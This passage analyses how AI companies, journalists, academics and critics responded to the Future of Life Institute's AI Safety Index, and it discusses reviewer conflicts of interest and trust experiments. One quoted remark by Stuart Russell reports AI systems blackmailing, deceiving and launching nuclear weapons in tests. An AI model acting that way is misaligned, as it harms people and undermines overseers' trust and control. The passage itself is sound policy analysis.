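But this indicator cannot explain Mistral's last place. If reviewers weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, raising Mistral from an F to an A+ on this one would lift its overall score by only about 0.08, from 0.33 to 0.41. That is still below the 0.47 scored by DeepSeek, which also publishes its model weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud release open models too, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Mistral also failed Governance & Accountability, where most of the evidence concerns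 whistleblowing, which is unrelated to how a company distributes its models. Mistral's objection would be stronger if it extended to the whole idea of a safety framework, which assumes that the developer keeps control of the model after release.

Google DeepMind has complained about missing evidence. In July 2025 a spokesperson said its approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured", according to The Guardian's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025). The remark covered both the index and a critical report that SaferAI had published the same day, so it did not single out the index's panel. The company could have added evidence by answering the survey for that edition but did not, though it answered the next one.

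By December 2025 the company no longer raised this complaint in public. *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches' and no tech firm has AI superintelligence*, a Euronews article (Davies, 2025), includes statements from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that describe their own safety work and do not dispute the grades. Google DeepMind pointed to its safety framework and its "rigorous, science-led approach" but did not answer the reviewers' criticism that it pays its outside evaluators. OpenAI said that it tests its models "both internally and with independent experts". This conflicts with the reviewers' finding that it had too little independent oversight, which OpenAI did not address.

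xAI's reply to the same edition was "Legacy media lies", which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), a Reuters report, took to be an automated response. It was aimed at the press, if at anyone. Anthropic, Meta and four other companies did not immediately reply to Reuters.

| Company | Edition | Objection to the method | Objection to the sponsor or panel |
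|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Jul 2025 | Does not count all its safety work | None |
| Google DeepMind | Dec 2025 | None | None |
| OpenAI | Dec 2025 | None | None |
| xAI | Dec 2025 | None | None |
| Mistral | Jul 2026 | Penalises open models | None |

Companies could have objected to particular reviewers. OpenAI had the best case in July 2026, two months after the reviewer Stuart Russell had testified against it as a paid expert, but the stories on that edition in Axios, AFP and eWeek carry no comment from OpenAI. A rival of Google could have objected to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's place on the first panel, because her 2024 biography lists her visiting post at Google and a past internship at DeepMind. No other reviewer's biography lists an internship at a graded company.

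The companies' restraint is weak evidence that they trust the panel. A company that publicly attacks a group of well-known professors prolongs the coverage of its bad grade. Companies may also raise objections privately with the institute or officials that they would not share with a reporter.

### How journalists describe the institute and the reviewers

Journalists differ more over the institute than over the reviewers. The table compares eight stories, including Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), from an independent journalist's newsletter, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The sample is small and not random.

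| Story | The institute | The reviewers | Mentions its campaigning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, Jul 2025 | Non-profit that campaigns for safer technology | AI experts, one of whom runs a campaign group | Yes |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer (Reuters), Dec 2025 | Nonprofit that has raised concerns about AI | Independent panel of experts | Not directly |
| Davies (Euronews), Dec 2025 | Non-profit organisation | Independent panel of experts | Yes |
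| Kulp (Fortune), Dec 2025 | "AI safety watchdog" | AI academics and governance experts | Yes |
| NDTV (AFP), Jul 2026 | "AI safety think tank" | Researchers and governance experts | No |
| Axios, Jul 2026 | Long-standing advocate of aggressive action on AI risk | Outside researchers and advocates who share its concerns | Yes |
| Krishan, Jul 2026 | No description | Independent experts | No |
| eWeek, Aug 2026 | No description | Technical and governance experts | No |

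None of the eight explains how the reviewers were chosen, so a reader would not learn that the institute picks them. The institute has never hidden this. Its first report says that Tegmark, then and now its most prominent spokesman, invited the panel.

Reuters mentions the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence and names two of the scientists behind it, but does not say that the institute organised it. Davies and Kulp both say it did, though neither adds that the index grades companies on whether they endorsed the call. Reuters also mentions that Elon Musk supported the institute early on, which is relevant because the story covers xAI's grade.

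"Think tank" and "watchdog" both sound more neutral than "campaign group". The institute calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank in Cumming. Reporters on deadline often copy such phrases from press releases, and in several of these stories they probably got "independent panel" the same way.

Axios goes furthest in questioning the panel's neutrality. Under the label "Yes, but", it reports that the institute has long pressed for strong action and that several panelists share its worries, naming Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. It then quotes Russell warning a UN conference in Geneva that AI systems were "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests", but does not mention his testimony against OpenAI. The paragraph describes the panel's intellectual conflicts of interest fairly but does not cover ties to the companies.

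The Independent made the opposite mistake from most other outlets. It attributed the December 2025 assessment to AI safety experts "at" the institute, so readers would think the institute's own staff had graded the companies. They would presumably trust the grades less than if they had known about the outside panel, but they would have a better idea of how much the institute decides.

The coverage quotes the institute more than the reviewers. Seven of the eight stories quote Tegmark, usually arguing for regulation, and only two quote a reviewer by name. He told Kulp that he would like "an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. He has told several reporters that American AI companies face less regulation than sandwich shops or restaurants. Such comments are reasonable for a campaigner, but they put the sponsor's policy argument next to the panel's grades, and a casual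 reader could easily take the two as one message.

In one case it is hard to tell whether the press is reporting the reviewers' opinion or Tegmark's. Tegmark told The Guardian in July 2025 that it was "pretty jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without publishing plans for the consequences. That December he told Kulp that "reviewers found this kind of jarring", and Fortune put the phrase in its headline. In July 2026 he described to Krishan "a jarring tension" between the companies' ambitions and their plans. The reviewers may have used the word too, but Tegmark uses it repeatedly himself.

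Some quotations are also misapplied. Krishan writes that reviewers dismissed the companies' recent calls for a coordinated pause as rhetoric that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the institute's report, those words refer to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakening or dropping their own pledges to pause, not to the calls for a coordinated pause.

Grants can also raise questions about the neutrality of journalists who cover the index. *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, on a site called NBC News Clone, reproduces an NBC News story on the December 2025 edition, which the site says it has rewritten. It ends with a note that the reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that has received funding from the Future of Life Institute, and that the center had no input in the reporting.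 If the copy is accurate, the reporter disclosed this indirect link to the institute, whereas Russell's biography in the index omits the closer link between the institute and his association.

### Academics, officials and critics

Academic institutions have mostly accepted the grades without question. When the first edition came out, John McDermid, a University of York professor who works on AI safety, described the low scores as "not unexpected", according to University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024). A United Nations University post called the grading a "rigorous process" with an independent panel. McDermid's reaction carries more weight because he was judging the result against his own knowledge of the field, while the post is close to the institute's description of itself.

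The institute does not look aligned with either American political party. In March 2026, according to the institute, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to partner with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The superintelligence statement drew signatures from both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute does take sides on AI, however, so officials of either party who want faster development could reasonably see it as an opponent.

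Some of the institute's critics share its dislike of how AI companies behave. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, responded to the 2023 pause letter with a statement. They argued that the letter stirred up fear about imagined future machines and ignored harms that AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology.

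The four were criticising the institute, not a panel, since the index did not exist for another twenty months. The index meets some of their criticism, as it has nine indicators on current harms and grades companies on watermarking, which they had agreed was a good idea. But they could point out that plans for controlling future AI make up a sixth of the grade, while no indicator covers workers' pay or conditions.

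### What experiments show about trust

Some evidence on whether reviewers lose credibility when they campaign comes from research on climate scientists. For *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,235 American adults to read one of six statements by a fictional scientist, ranging from plain information about climate change to support for a particular policy.

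Readers found the scientist less credible only when he argued for building more nuclear power plants. They found him about equally credible in the other five groups, including the one where he argued for another specific policy, limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. None of the six statements significantly changed how much readers trusted climate scientists as a group.

Scientists therefore don't lose people's trust just by taking a position, but they can lose it by taking a particular one. A reviewer who warns about AI risk would probably keep readers' trust, while one who calls for a ban on superintelligence might or might not, depending on how readers feel about such a ban. The experiment also differs from the index because its fictional scientist did not grade anyone. Someone might accept a climate scientist's support for emission limits and still object if he were grading power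 companies on their emissions.

Funding has a clearer effect, at least on doctors. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American internal medicine specialists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or did not mention funding.

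| Comparison | Odds ratio for willingness to prescribe | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Company funding, against no mention of funding | 0.68 | 0.49–0.94 |
| Company funding, against NIH funding | 0.52 | 0.37–0.71 |
| Low rigour, against medium | 0.64 | 0.46–0.89 |
| High rigour, against medium | 3.07 | 2.18–4.32 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less willing to prescribe the drug. If half of them would have prescribed it after reading a summary that did not mention funding, a ratio of 0.68 would bring that down to about 40%. Naming a company as the funder reduced their willingness to prescribe about as much as lowering the trial's rigour from medium to low. The doctors also rated company-funded trials as less rigorous than identical trials with no funder named, and the effect was similar at every level of rigour.

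Neither experiment tested an AI scorecard, and readers might treat the institute's money more like a public grant than a drug company's. But the second experiment suggests why a sponsor might hesitate to publish its reviewers' ties. Mentioning his association's $3.8 million in grants in Russell's biography would probably make some readers trust his grades less, even if he had graded fairly. Leaving the grants out would not harm the institute until somebody noticed.

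The doctors responded much more strongly to high rigour than to the funder's name. If readers of the index respond the same way, the institute could publish the ties and still gain more trust than it loses, provided it also shows how carefully the panel graded. It could, for example, print the spread of grades behind each average.
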